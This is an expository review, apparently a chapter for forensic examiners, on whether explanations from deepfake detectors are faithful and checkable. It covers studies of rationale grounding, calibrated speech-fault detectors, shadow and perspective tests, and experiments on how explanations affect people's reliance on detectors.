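Many developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning. The software samples several answers to the same picture, gives each a reward and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Fake*, trained a detector for images, sound, video and talking-head clips with this reward:

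$$r = 0.3\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{label}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{box}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{interval}}$$

An answer earns the format reward if it has a reasoning passage and a verdict in the required layout. The label reward is for a correct verdict, and the other two are for marking the altered region or stretch of time accurately. Two answers that give the same verdict and mark the same region or stretch of time therefore earn the same reward, even if the reasoning is sound in one and nonsense in the other.

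### When the text changes and the verdict does not

If the reasons in a detector's explanation produced its verdict, making those reasons worse should also make detection worse. Li and colleagues report that when they removed the explanation-related terms from the reward, the explanations became much less similar in meaning to the reference explanations, while detection stayed almost the same. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly shapes the rationales. If so, the model's verdict does not depend on how good its explanation is.

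There is little evidence for this. Li and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, and their published reward has no term that scores the text, so it is unclear what they removed. Reinforcement learning as a whole also changed more than the wording, since accuracy rose from 83% to 90% on video and from 88% to 92% on images when they added it.

Their other results do not answer the question either. Ten experts rated the explanations for factual correctness and usefulness, with averages between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5, depending on the medium. An explanation can get such a rating by describing the picture well, even if it played no part in the verdict.

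In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026) trained a model to write a rationale and then a verdict, without giving it reference explanations. They rewarded it for the right format and a correct verdict, so it could use whatever reasons earned the reward. The model can also skip the rationale and give a score directly. On fakes made from a source of faces that it had not trained on, its average AUC was 0.935 when it answered directly and 0.816 when it wrote a rationale first. Hopf and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the scores, which are almost always close to 0 or 1 after the model writes a rationale, so doubtful cases no longer stand out.

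This gives a supplier a good reason to take the score from a direct answer and generate the rationale in a separate run. The examiner would then see the score and the rationale side by side, although they came from different calculations. The rationale might even lead to a different verdict from the one on the screen. The examiner can find out that the two were produced separately only from the documentation or by asking the supplier.

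Hopf and colleagues also tested the written rationales by removing the features they named. In 50 images that the model had classified correctly, they covered the named feature and compared the result with covering a matching part of the face. The model's error, meaning the probability it gave to the wrong answer, was 45% larger when the named feature was covered. This is some evidence that the rationales pointed to regions that mattered. But a 45% increase can be as small as a change from 0.020 to 0.029, and because the test used only correct answers, it does not show whether the rationales for mistakes are accurate. It also does not test the stated reason, since covering the eyes could raise the error even if the model did not rely on their looking glassy.

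### Does the text point to the right evidence?

Most researchers test whether a rationale is grounded, not whether it drove the verdict. A grounded rationale names the altered object and describes signs that are really in the picture. The older method scores a rationale by its similarity to a reference text. A rationale that cites the wrong person's shadow can still score well, because nearly all its words match the reference.

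Narang and colleagues therefore added two measures. A small language model lists the objects and the pieces of evidence in the detector's text and in the reference text, and then checks which items in each list the other text supports. Precision *P* is the share of the detector's items that the reference supports, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's items that the detector's text covers. The score combines them:

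$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a detector's text cites four pieces of evidence and the reference lists three, with only one in both. Then *P* is 0.25, *R* is 0.33 and the score is 0.29. Narang and colleagues call the score EntityScore for objects and EvidenceScore for evidence. They also use *F*<sub>1</sub> for detection, where it combines sensitivity with the share of "fake" labels that were correct.

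The table gives their results for the detailed explanations. In each cell, the first number is for the generators in the training data and the second is for new generators.

| Model | Detection | Text similarity | Right object | Right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, trained on the collection | 0.96 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.45 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained on the collection | 0.94 → 0.33 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.22 |
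| Qwen-3.5-4B, without this training | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.27 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, without this training | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.17 → 0.14 |

On new generators, LLaVA's detection score fell by about three quarters and its evidence score by almost half, but the similarity of its text to the reference fell by only 9%. Its explanations therefore sounded nearly as good as before, even though the detector had stopped working. The untrained Qwen model found hardly any of the fakes and still reached a similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.70 for an excellent detector, so this measure is of little use to an examiner.

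When five annotators described the signs of manipulation in the same ten pictures, their agreement was 0.50 for objects and 0.44 for evidence. By that standard, the scores of 0.46 and 0.37 on familiar generators are better than they look, though ten pictures are too few for a firm benchmark. Human disagreement does less to explain the drop to 0.22 on new generators.

EntityScore and EvidenceScore compare the detector's explanation with a reference text written by a model that had seen the original picture. A high score therefore means that the detector wrote what an informed observer would have written, but it may have reached its verdict in another way. Readers' preferences are no better a guide, because they reflect how plausible an explanation is and how well it fits the picture. In the same project, people preferred the machine-written reference explanations to those by human annotators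 in 62% of comparisons and chose the human version in 30%.

*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between detection and evidence in a public competition, which scored the finalists on 200,000 hidden test images from this collection. The winning team scored 0.94 for detection, 0.53 for naming the right object and 0.42 for giving the right evidence. Its simple explanations scored 0.98 for readability on another automatic measure. The team with the best detection score came second because its explanations were less well grounded.

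All five finalists combined a detector with a language model that wrote the text. Some passed the detector's features or a map of suspicious regions to the language model, which could help it find the right object. The official score did not measure whether the text matched the detector's calculation, so a team could have won with an excellent detector and a language model that wrote excellent text independently of it.

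### Automatic judges and invented artefacts

A detector can also describe an artefact that is not in the picture. Checking for this by hand takes time, so Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, trained a vision-language model, DeepfakeJudge, to do it. Given the image and its true label, the judge rates an explanation from 1 to 5 or picks the better of two. To make the training material, another model wrote progressively worse versions of good explanations, most of which were based on human annotations.

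The larger version of the judge picked the better rationale in 96.2% of the test pairs, and in 98.9% of a smaller, human-labelled set. These percentages are high partly because the pairs were easy. The main test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, and the smaller set included only cases where two annotators agreed. A much larger model without this training reached 99.4% on the smaller set.

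The judge is still useful for comparing tools. Kuckreja and colleagues used its smaller version to rate existing systems' explanations of pictures from recent generators. Two systems built for explainable detection, SIDA and GenBuster++, averaged 2.32 and 2.33, while the best general-purpose model averaged 3.59. The three scored almost the same on a standard text-similarity measure (0.58, 0.57 and 0.60). SIDA and GenBuster++ also classified only 48% and 50% of the pictures correctly, which is no better than guessing. Kuckreja and colleagues found that existing systems often cited lighting or colour when the real fault was in an object's geometry or texture.

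The judge has two drawbacks for casework. First, it needs the true label, which is what the court is trying to establish. If the examiner labelled the assault video "fake", the judge would give a high rating to a good argument for that label, even if the video is genuine. Second, it rates how well the text fits the picture, so it cannot detect a rationale that describes real blur but had no connection with the detector's score.

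Counts of invented artefacts vary with the definition. Hopf and colleagues reported a rate of 7.5% for their model on 40 images, but they counted a rationale as sound if at least one of its artefacts matched a human annotation. When they checked 20 explanations claim by claim, 95.7% of the claims had support in the image, compared with 96.4% for explanations by people. They used another language model, Google's Gemini, as the judge in both checks.

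In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) gave six multimodal language models 50 genuine photographs of faces and 350 synthetic ones from seven recent generators. Average accuracy on single images ranged from 56.8% for Seed 1.6 to 78.8% for GPT-5.2. On images from Gemini 3, the six models averaged 50.4%. One researcher then read the models' reasons for ten images that each model had judged five times, and recorded no invented artefacts. Salamon and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning.

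Salamon and colleagues' result supports a weaker conclusion. Their audit defined a hallucination as a correct verdict with false support, so an artefact that a model invented to support a wrong verdict would have counted only as an incorrect detection. About 80 of the 288 answers were wrong, and all of those came with coherent reasons. Salamon and colleagues also acknowledge that a single auditor may see what he or she expects. Even accurate descriptions would not show that the described features produced the verdicts.

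The errors matter more to an examiner than the absence of invention. Four of the six models called one synthetic portrait real in all five runs. An examiner who reran one of them would have got the same wrong verdict, with sensible reasons each time. Neither coherent reasons nor consistency between runs therefore protects against a wrong verdict.

### Right answers from irrelevant cues

A detector can also be right for a reason that has nothing to do with forgery. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to discover that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. Imperfect maps can therefore help developers find a shortcut, especially if it occupies a fixed place in the picture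 and the developers can examine many images.

Deepfake detectors use shortcuts that are harder to see. Narang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the image features of three widely used vision models. The classifiers separated real from fake very well on the training generators but did little better than chance on new ones, and making them more complex did not help. Narang and colleagues infer that detectors trained in this way learn the statistical traces of particular generators instead of visible faults such as implausible lighting. This is indirect evidence about the language models in the table, which were not the models tested, but relying on such traces would explain why their detection scores collapsed.

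If this is right, a rationale can be accurate in every detail and still be unfaithful. An edited photograph may contain a visibly misplaced shadow and a noise pattern from the generator that is too faint for anyone to see. If the detector responds to the noise but the rationale describes the shadow, both the verdict and the rationale are correct on familiar generators, so a test that scores them separately reveals no problem. The connection between them matters when a new generator leaves a different noise pattern, or when a genuine photograph has an odd shadow.

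Hidden watermarks are another possible shortcut. Google embeds an invisible signal called SynthID in pictures that Gemini generates, and a model could use it to recognise a fake while citing skin texture in its explanation. Salamon and colleagues tested Gemini on pictures with the signal and on copies from which they had tried to remove it. Accuracy was 10% lower on the pictures with the signal, so there is no indication that Gemini used it. However, they made the copies by passing the pictures through a second image generator, which may have left traces of its own and made the copies easier to detect.

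### Signs that an explanation only looks transparent

Few examiners can inspect a detector's weights, but they can run the tool on test clips and ask the supplier questions. Any of the following is a reason to give an explanation no weight:

- Covering the highlighted or named region changes the score no more than covering a similar region elsewhere.
- The heat map looks much the same when the supplier draws it from a copy of the detector with random weights.
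- The rationale would fit almost any clip, because it mentions "unnatural lighting" or "blurred areas" without a frame, a time or a place.
- The tool treats opposite findings as evidence of forgery. In one example from Hopf and colleagues, the rationale gave very consistent lighting as a possible sign of AI generation, while other detectors cite inconsistent lighting.
- The rationales for the laboratory's known errors are as specific and as confident as those for its correct results.
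- The score comes from one model, or from one run, and the text from another.
- The supplier's only evidence for the explanations is that readers liked them or that they resemble reference texts.

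## What kind of explanation can an examiner check?

An explanation that survives those tests describes the detector correctly, but the examiner has to give an opinion about the video. Suppose four tools label the assault video fake, each for a different reason. The first tool's reason is that the lighting looks unnatural, which no observation could prove wrong. The second highlights the defendant's mouth. This is a claim about the detector, and the examiner can test it only by running the detector again. The third tool's reason is that the teeth are blurred, which anyone can confirm, but teeth are also blurred in genuine phone footage. The fourth tool's reason is that the shadow of the defendant's raised arm cannot come from the street lamp that casts the complainant's shadow. The examiner can test this with a ruler, and a genuine recording of a street with a single lamp would pass the test.

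An explanation is checkable if it makes a claim about the item that an examiner can test without relying on the detector. It is also useful if the claim is true of fakes more often than of genuine recordings. It does not have to be faithful to how the detector reached its result. For example, an explanation might cite an impossible shadow. If the examiner confirms that the shadow is impossible, that finding stands independently of the detector, which may have ignored the shadow. If the shadow is correct, the examiner can discard that reason.

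Forensic experts relied on such claims long before deepfakes. In 2004 somebody combined two photographs to show the presidential candidate John Kerry beside Jane Fonda at an anti-war protest. According to Longreads (2026), Farid reasoned that such a composite should contain detectable differences in lighting. Anyone with the picture can look for them.

### A speech detector built from named faults

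Negroni, Wang and colleagues apply this idea to speech in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*. Their detector has five small sub-models, each measuring one known fault of speech synthesis. They trained each sub-model only on real speech, using two copies of every recording, one unchanged and one with the fault added. The fault was the only difference between "genuine" and "fake", so the sub-model could not learn from compression settings or other incidental features of the recordings. They also restricted the input to most sub-models. The pitch sub-model, for example, receives ten numbers that summarise how the pitch moves.

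The table shows how well each sub-model recognised fakes from a real synthesis system known for its fault. The equal error rate (EER) is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags.

| Fault | How the researchers simulated it | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural pitch | Rescale and shuffle short stretches of the pitch curve, or flatten it | 0.776 | 29% |
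| Oversmoothed spectrum | Blur the changes in the voice's frequency content over time | 0.976 | 7% |
| Degraded phase | Discard the timing of the sound's component waves and rebuild it by a crude rule | 0.985 | 6% |
| Energy drops | Make a short stretch quieter | 0.882 | 23% |
| Tonal artefacts | Add one or two narrow whistling resonances | 0.848 | 23% |

A sub-model's raw score *s* has no fixed meaning as evidence, so the researchers convert it into the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Their best method assumes that the scores of fake and genuine clips follow two bell curves of the same width *σ*, centred on *μ<sub>f</sub>* and *μ<sub>g</sub>*. The log-likelihood ratio is then

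$$\ell = \frac{\mu_f - \mu_g}{\sigma^2}\left(s - \frac{\mu_f + \mu_g}{2}\right)$$

Suppose fakes average 0.7, genuine clips average 0.3 and *σ* is 0.5. A score of 0.9 gives ℓ = 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. A score of 0.5, halfway between the averages, gives ℓ = 0 and a ratio of 1.

The detector adds the five values. For one synthesis system, they average 0.03 for pitch, 0.24 for smoothing, 1.03 for phase, 1.25 for energy and 0.04 for tones. A clip with these values would total 2.59, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13. The examiner can see that nearly all the support comes from phase and energy, and can measure both in the recording with other software.

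Adding the logarithms multiplies the ratios, which is correct only if the faults occur independently among fakes and also among genuine clips. Suppose two sub-models each react to 60% of fakes and 20% of genuine clips. Each reaction has a ratio of 3, and together they seem to give 9. But if the two always react to the same clips, the second adds nothing and the ratio is still 3. Such overlap is a real risk because a vocoder, the program that produces the final sound wave, can both smooth the spectrum and damage the phase. Negroni and colleagues consider independence a practical approximation. In their tests, the sum did better than taking the largest value or learning weights for the five.

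### When the calibration clips do not match the case

On ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech, the sum had an EER of 19.8%. To test the size of the ratios as well as their order, the researchers used the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{\text{fakes}}\log_2\left(1+e^{-\ell}\right) + \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{\text{genuine}}\log_2\left(1+e^{\ell}\right)\right]$$

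A tool that always reports a ratio of 1 has a cost of exactly 1, so a tool with a higher cost is worse than no tool. The sum had a cost of 0.638 when the researchers calibrated on fakes pooled from several systems in ASVspoof 2019 and used the same pool for every sub-model. The cost stayed above 1 when they calibrated on the simulated faults, on older fakes, or on fakes chosen separately to suit each sub-model. Fifty clips from each system in the pool were enough, so the choice of clips mattered much more than their number. The result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because three of the ten systems in the test had also supplied clips for calibration.

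The researchers then applied the detector, with the same calibration, to two newer collections. Each cell of the table shows the average for genuine clips, followed by the average for fakes. The last row gives the column totals.

| Sub-model | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | SpoofCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.00 / 0.01 | −0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Smoothing | −0.10 / 0.02 | −0.16 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.24 |
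| Phase | −0.39 / 0.23 | −0.14 / 0.14 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| Energy | −0.49 / 0.55 | −0.25 / −0.19 | −1.10 / −0.96 |
| Tones | −0.09 / 0.13 | −0.13 / −0.11 | −0.36 / 0.21 |
| Sum | −1.07 / 0.94 | −0.69 / 0.00 | −1.20 / −0.43 |

Fakes still have higher totals than genuine clips, but zero is no longer the neutral point. The average fake in SpoofCeleb, whose genuine speech comes from everyday recordings, has a total of −0.43. An examiner who relied on that total would report weak support for "genuine". The smoothing sub-model gave genuine speech a higher average than fakes. The explanation may then be correct, because the recording is smooth, but the weight attached to it is wrong.

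The assault video would be harder still, because the researchers left out clips that had been through further processing, and the defendant's shout may have been sent through a messaging app. Before using the five values, the laboratory would have to recalibrate them with genuine and fake clips sent through the same app.

### Drawing lines on the picture

An examiner can check some physical claims without a trained model. A camera maps a point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) in the scene to the position (*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*) in the picture, where *f* is the focal length and *Z* the distance from the camera. If the point moves away along a straight line in the direction (*a*, *b*, *c*), its image approaches (*fa*/*c*, *fb*/*c*). This limit doesn't depend on where the point started, so all lines with that direction in the scene share the same vanishing point in the picture. Farid (2022), in *Perspective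 (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, derives three tests from this geometry.

| Test | Lines the examiner draws | What has to be true of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point | Along edges that should be parallel, such as floor tiles and a worktop | The edges are straight, parallel and recede from the camera |
| Shadow | Through points on a shadow and the matching points on the object | One light dominates |
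| Reflection | Through points on an object and their reflections | The mirror is flat |

In each test, the lines should meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame. With three or more lines, software can find the point with the smallest total squared distance from them, and its distance from each line shows how far that line misses. Small misses can come from careless marking or a lens that bends straight lines, while large ones suggest a physical inconsistency. In *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, Farid recommends points that are easy to match, such as the corner of a cube, and warns that when lines are nearly parallel, small errors can greatly shift the meeting point. In the assault video, motion blur on the raised arm could make the matching points too uncertain to use.

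In 2022 these tests easily identified images from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 as fake. Farid found inconsistent perspective in all 25 kitchens it generated and inconsistent shadows in all 25 pictures of cubes. Generators have since improved. Farid now sees much more realistic shadows, according to The Daily Wire's account of a New York Times report, and *ControlVP* (2025) presents a tool that gives AI-generated images consistent vanishing points. Failing a carefully applied test is still strong evidence of manipulation, but passing one is weak evidence of authenticity. Passing is even weaker evidence against a face swap or a lip-sync fake, because these leave the real shadows and walls in place.

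The examiner has to draw the lines even if a detector's text describes a wrong shadow. In *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026), a panel of vision-language models was right about 51% of the time on mirrored shadows and 52% on wrong shadows redrawn by an image editor, which is close to chance. Accuracy fell as the researchers removed other traces of editing, so the models had mostly responded to those traces rather than to the light. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) lists similar risks, such as a model detecting the boundary of a pasted shadow instead of its direction. People also judge shadows poorly by eye, but an examiner who draws the lines does not have to rely on an impression.

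### Tying the text to separate evidence

Several developers now give the language model other evidence to write about. *ClueAegis* (2026) organises its reasoning around 12 named forensic skills and uses separate software to extract shadows and outline objects. If the examiner can see the extracted shadow, it is a convenient starting point for a manual test.

*VIGIL* (Li, Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a detector that works in two stages. A language model first looks at a face and chooses which parts to inspect. The software supplies extra measurements of those parts only after the model has chosen them. The measurements come from two other networks, one of which analyses the frequency spectrum, meaning how strongly coarse and fine patterns occur in the picture. During training, a separate language model reads the evidence without the verdict, and the detector earns a reward only if this model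 reaches the same verdict and that verdict is correct.

The extra measurements affect the result. In an early version of the detector, replacing them with zeros lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 85.0%. Using them makes the explanation better grounded, but an examiner still cannot necessarily check it. In a sample explanation of a synthetic portrait, the mouth looks realistic but has "periodic anomalies" in its frequency pattern. The text does not give the pattern's spacing, its strength or the normal range for skin, so an examiner would not know what to measure. Li, Xu and Chen had AI models rate the quality of the reasoning, but these ratings do not show whether an examiner could repeat it.

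Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, come closer to an explanation an examiner can check. They draw heat maps of a recording for existing speech detectors, turn the bright areas into ranges of time and frequency, and give these to a language model that can also process the sound. The model's explanation has to name a time range and a frequency range. An examiner can listen to that moment and look for a join in the sound.

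The researchers tested the explanations' time ranges on recordings that were only partly fake. Inside accuracy is the share of explanations whose time range lies wholly within a fake stretch. It was 5% when the language model had only the sound, 49% with all the maps from one detector, and 81% with a single mapping method called LIME. Very short ranges do well on this measure. If the fake stretch runs from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, a range from 1.4 to 1.5 counts as correct although it covers only a tenth of the fake. On average, the LIME ranges overlapped less with the fake stretches than the ranges from the sound alone did. An examiner should therefore start with the given range but also listen to the rest of the recording.

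Readers' preferences were again a poor guide to accuracy. Twenty people, most with no background in audio, preferred the explanations that combined three detectors, but only 30% of those explanations gave a time range inside a fake stretch. The researchers had told them that every clip was fake and had used only fakes that the detectors classified correctly. Li, Sun and colleagues also found genuine speech harder to explain. Their example explanation for a genuine clip describes a clear, natural voice with some breathiness, which a good fake might also have. A "genuine" verdict usually rests on finding no fault, so it doesn't give an examiner a fault to check at a stated moment, as a "fake" verdict can.

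### A tool that recommends nothing

Most of these tools still attach their reasons to a verdict. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends who give advice. Bluster recommends a decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller thinks decision tools should be more like Prudence, and calls this approach "evaluative AI". In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three and shows the signs for and against whichever one the doctor selects. Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions by accountable people who have time to explore the options, which describes forensic work well.

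For the assault video, such a tool would show the evidence for and against "authentic" and "synthetic" without a score of 0.91. The speech detector's five positive and negative values are already almost in this form. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity, under the name "weight of evidence", and *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies it to images of skin lesions.

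Experiments have given mixed results. Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw the evidence for all three answers, with no recommendation, made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence. They followed wrong advice less often, but rejected right advice slightly more often.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that strangers earned more than the median income. Their average squared error was 0.230 with evaluative AI, 0.200 without help and 0.173 with a plain recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25. Participants had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% of the evaluative group did so in every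 round. Miller had foreseen that people might ignore the evidence. A laboratory can reduce this risk by requiring examiners to record each item.

The best evidence for withholding the verdict comes from *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), which used word puzzles as a stand-in for forensic matching. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a theme was present among 16 words, with AI help that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they answered "present", and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those who had no AI. They were also the slowest group, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the fastest group, who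 saw only a recommendation. In casework, a lower threshold for "fake" would lead examiners to wrongly reject more genuine recordings. None of the three experiments involved forensic examiners or disputed recordings, so the size of the effect in a forensic laboratory is unknown.

### The cost in accuracy

The strongest signs of a fake may be statistical patterns that no person can see, so an examiner who accepts only checkable reasons could be less accurate. Negroni and colleagues acknowledge that their sub-models perform well below the best speech detectors. In VIGIL, the frequency spectrum was the most influential of the added signals. This loss of accuracy could grow as generators get better at rendering shadows and perspective.

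Some of the lost accuracy would not have been available in casework anyway. As an experiment, Negroni and colleagues added a sixth sub-model that measures only the lengths of silences, which are known to differ between the genuine and fake clips in ASVspoof 2019. The EER fell from 19.8% to about 12%. For one synthesis system that the other five sub-models had barely detected, silence alone gave a log-likelihood ratio of 2.27, or a likelihood ratio of nearly 10. The difference in silences is a quirk of this dataset and could mislead an examiner elsewhere. Because the sub-model's contribution was labelled and scored separately, the researchers could see and remove it, whereas a single large network could have used the same quirk without anyone noticing.

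An examiner can also check invisible patterns, such as phase or a camera sensor's noise, if a second laboratory measures them with its own software. The laboratory needs to know what to measure, where, and which values are normal in genuine recordings. If the text gave the spacing of the periodic pattern in VIGIL's claim about the mouth, an examiner could check the claim by computing the spectrum of that region and looking for a peak.

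Some detectors also rely on patterns that are spread over thousands of a network's weights and that nobody can name. Ignoring a detector for that reason would waste evidence. If the laboratory has measured the likelihood ratio of a score on material like the assault video, the examiner can report that ratio without any explanation. An explanation that nobody can check does not justify raising the ratio.

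## Do explanations help people follow a detector only when it is right?

Even a checkable explanation helps only if it leads examiners to rely on the detector appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In many experiments, explanations have made people follow advice more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations have helped mainly in tasks where they made the answer quick to check. Nearly all the participants were lay people, and nobody knows how similarly forensic examiners would respond.

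### Counting switches and refusals

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by asking for two judgements. A person judges the item alone, sees the AI's advice and then judges again. The first judgement is necessary because someone who ends up agreeing with a correct detector might have given the same answer without it. If the only possible answers are "real" and "fake" and the detector contradicts the first judgement, exactly one of them is right. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

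$$\text{correct-switch rate} = \frac{\text{cases with first judgement wrong, advice right, final judgement right}}{\text{cases with first judgement wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{correct-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{cases with first judgement right, advice wrong, final judgement right}}{\text{cases with first judgement right, advice wrong}}$$

Someone who always follows the detector has a correct-switch rate of 100% and a correct-refusal rate of 0%. These rates are reversed for someone who always ignores it. Someone who follows it only when it is right would have 100% for both.

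Suppose a laboratory tests two groups of examiners on 100 clips of known origin, using a detector that classifies 80 of them correctly. One group sees only the detector's score, and the other also sees an explanation. Both groups make the same first judgements.

| First judgement | Detector | Clips | Right in the end, score only | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
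| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 69 | 75 |

The explanation made examiners more willing to follow the detector but no better at choosing when to do so. When the detector contradicted them, examiners who saw only the score followed 40% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Those who also saw the explanation followed 70% and 60%, so the difference between right and wrong advice was ten percentage points in both groups. The correct-switch rate was therefore higher with the explanation (70% instead of 40%), but the correct-refusal rate was lower (40% instead of 70%). Accuracy rose from 69% to 75% only because the detector was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements.

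The same change in behaviour would do harm on phone footage, where Postiglione and colleagues found people more accurate than detectors (78% against 54%). For every 100 such videos, the person is right and the detector wrong in 24 more cases than the reverse. An explanation that made people defer to the detector more often, whether or not it was right, would therefore lower their accuracy.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI judged half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's advice, while the other also saw highlights of the words that most influenced the AI. The correct-switch rate was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The correct-refusal rate was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with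 them, a difference well within chance.

Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than raise reliance in general. But their results are uncertain enough that the rate of correct refusals could have fallen by about ten percentage points, which would cancel the gain in correct switches. People with highlights finished with 56% accuracy, not significantly better than the 54% they scored alone.

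People sometimes change their judgements without any advice. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people the same videos twice, without a detector, and told them the right answer after each judgement. On the second viewing, people reversed 28% of their judgements in one collection of videos and 33% in another. Some of these reversals were from right to wrong, even though they had already been told the answer. An experiment on explanations therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same advice without the explanations.

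*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports that people did equally well in a deepfake detection task whether they saw the AI's advice while deciding or after an initial evaluation. Asking for a first judgement might still change how people use the advice.

### The study of 381 UK residents

The most direct test on deepfakes is *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), a workshop paper from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. In an online study, a representative sample of 381 UK residents judged facial images with the help of an AI detector. Visual explanations significantly increased their accuracy and trust in the detector, but did not improve appropriate reliance. Participants who saw the explanations often followed wrong advice and rejected right advice.

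The table above shows that accuracy can rise without better reliance if people follow a mostly correct detector more often. That cannot fully explain the result here, because participants also rejected correct advice. The explanations may have helped some people see a flaw that the detector had missed. Such cases would raise accuracy, but neither rate would include them, because the first judgement and the advice were both wrong.

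The result should worry a laboratory that plans to judge explanations by accuracy alone. If the 381 participants had been examiners, the laboratory would have seen more right answers and more trust, and might have concluded that its staff could now catch the detector's mistakes. However, the participants were not experts and they judged still images of faces, so a trained examiner judging the assault video might do better or worse.

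### Why liking an explanation proves little

Many developers test explanations by asking people what they think of them. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that rewrites a detector's technical explanation in simple language and shows the suspect picture beside a reconstruction of what the original might have looked like. Fifteen people used it on ten images. They preferred the simple explanation in 65% of cases and reported less mental effort in 81%. Afterwards, 80% said they felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. Participants rated the simple explanations as significantly easier and clearer than the technical ones, but not significantly more accurate.

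All ten images were manipulated, so a person who believed every explanation would never have been misled. Nobody tested whether participants would reject an explanation when the detector wrongly flagged a genuine photograph, or whether their new confidence was justified. The reconstruction makes this omission more serious, because an image editor could generate a false "original" for a genuine photograph too, and the comparison might look just as convincing.

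*From Prediction to Explanation* (Tariq, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate tool called DF-P2E. It draws a heat map, uses a captioning model to describe the highlighted regions, and uses a language model to rewrite the caption for a particular reader, such as a journalist or an investigator, who can then ask it further questions. Tariq and colleagues asked people how useful, understandable and explainable they found the system, and report significant improvements in trust and engagement.

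Developers can use these ratings to judge whether the text is readable, but the ratings don't show examiners whether it helps people reject wrong verdicts. The caption and the account are both based on the heat map, so if the map highlights an irrelevant region, they may describe the mistake fluently. People might then rate the explanation highly and be more likely to accept a false result.

People's reports of their own reliance also only weakly predict what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to report higher reliance, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence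 tended to report lower reliance. Even a perfect questionnaire about reliance would measure only how often people follow the AI, not whether they follow it when it is right.

*Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* describes an experiment in which 292 people in the UK judged disinformation images and then saw a detection tool's verdict, which was always correct. How much they relied on it depended on how realistic the image looked and how confident they were. The experiment recorded real decisions and is useful evidence about people switching to a correct verdict, but it didn't test whether they would reject a wrong one.

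People's confidence in their own judgement is a poor reason for accepting or rejecting a detector's verdict. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 young adults to judge short videos of public figures. The participants were right about 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but their average confidence was almost identical, at 3.57 and 3.56 out of 5. Their confidence therefore didn't reflect their lower accuracy on the deepfakes, where they most needed help.

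### What a bare prediction does

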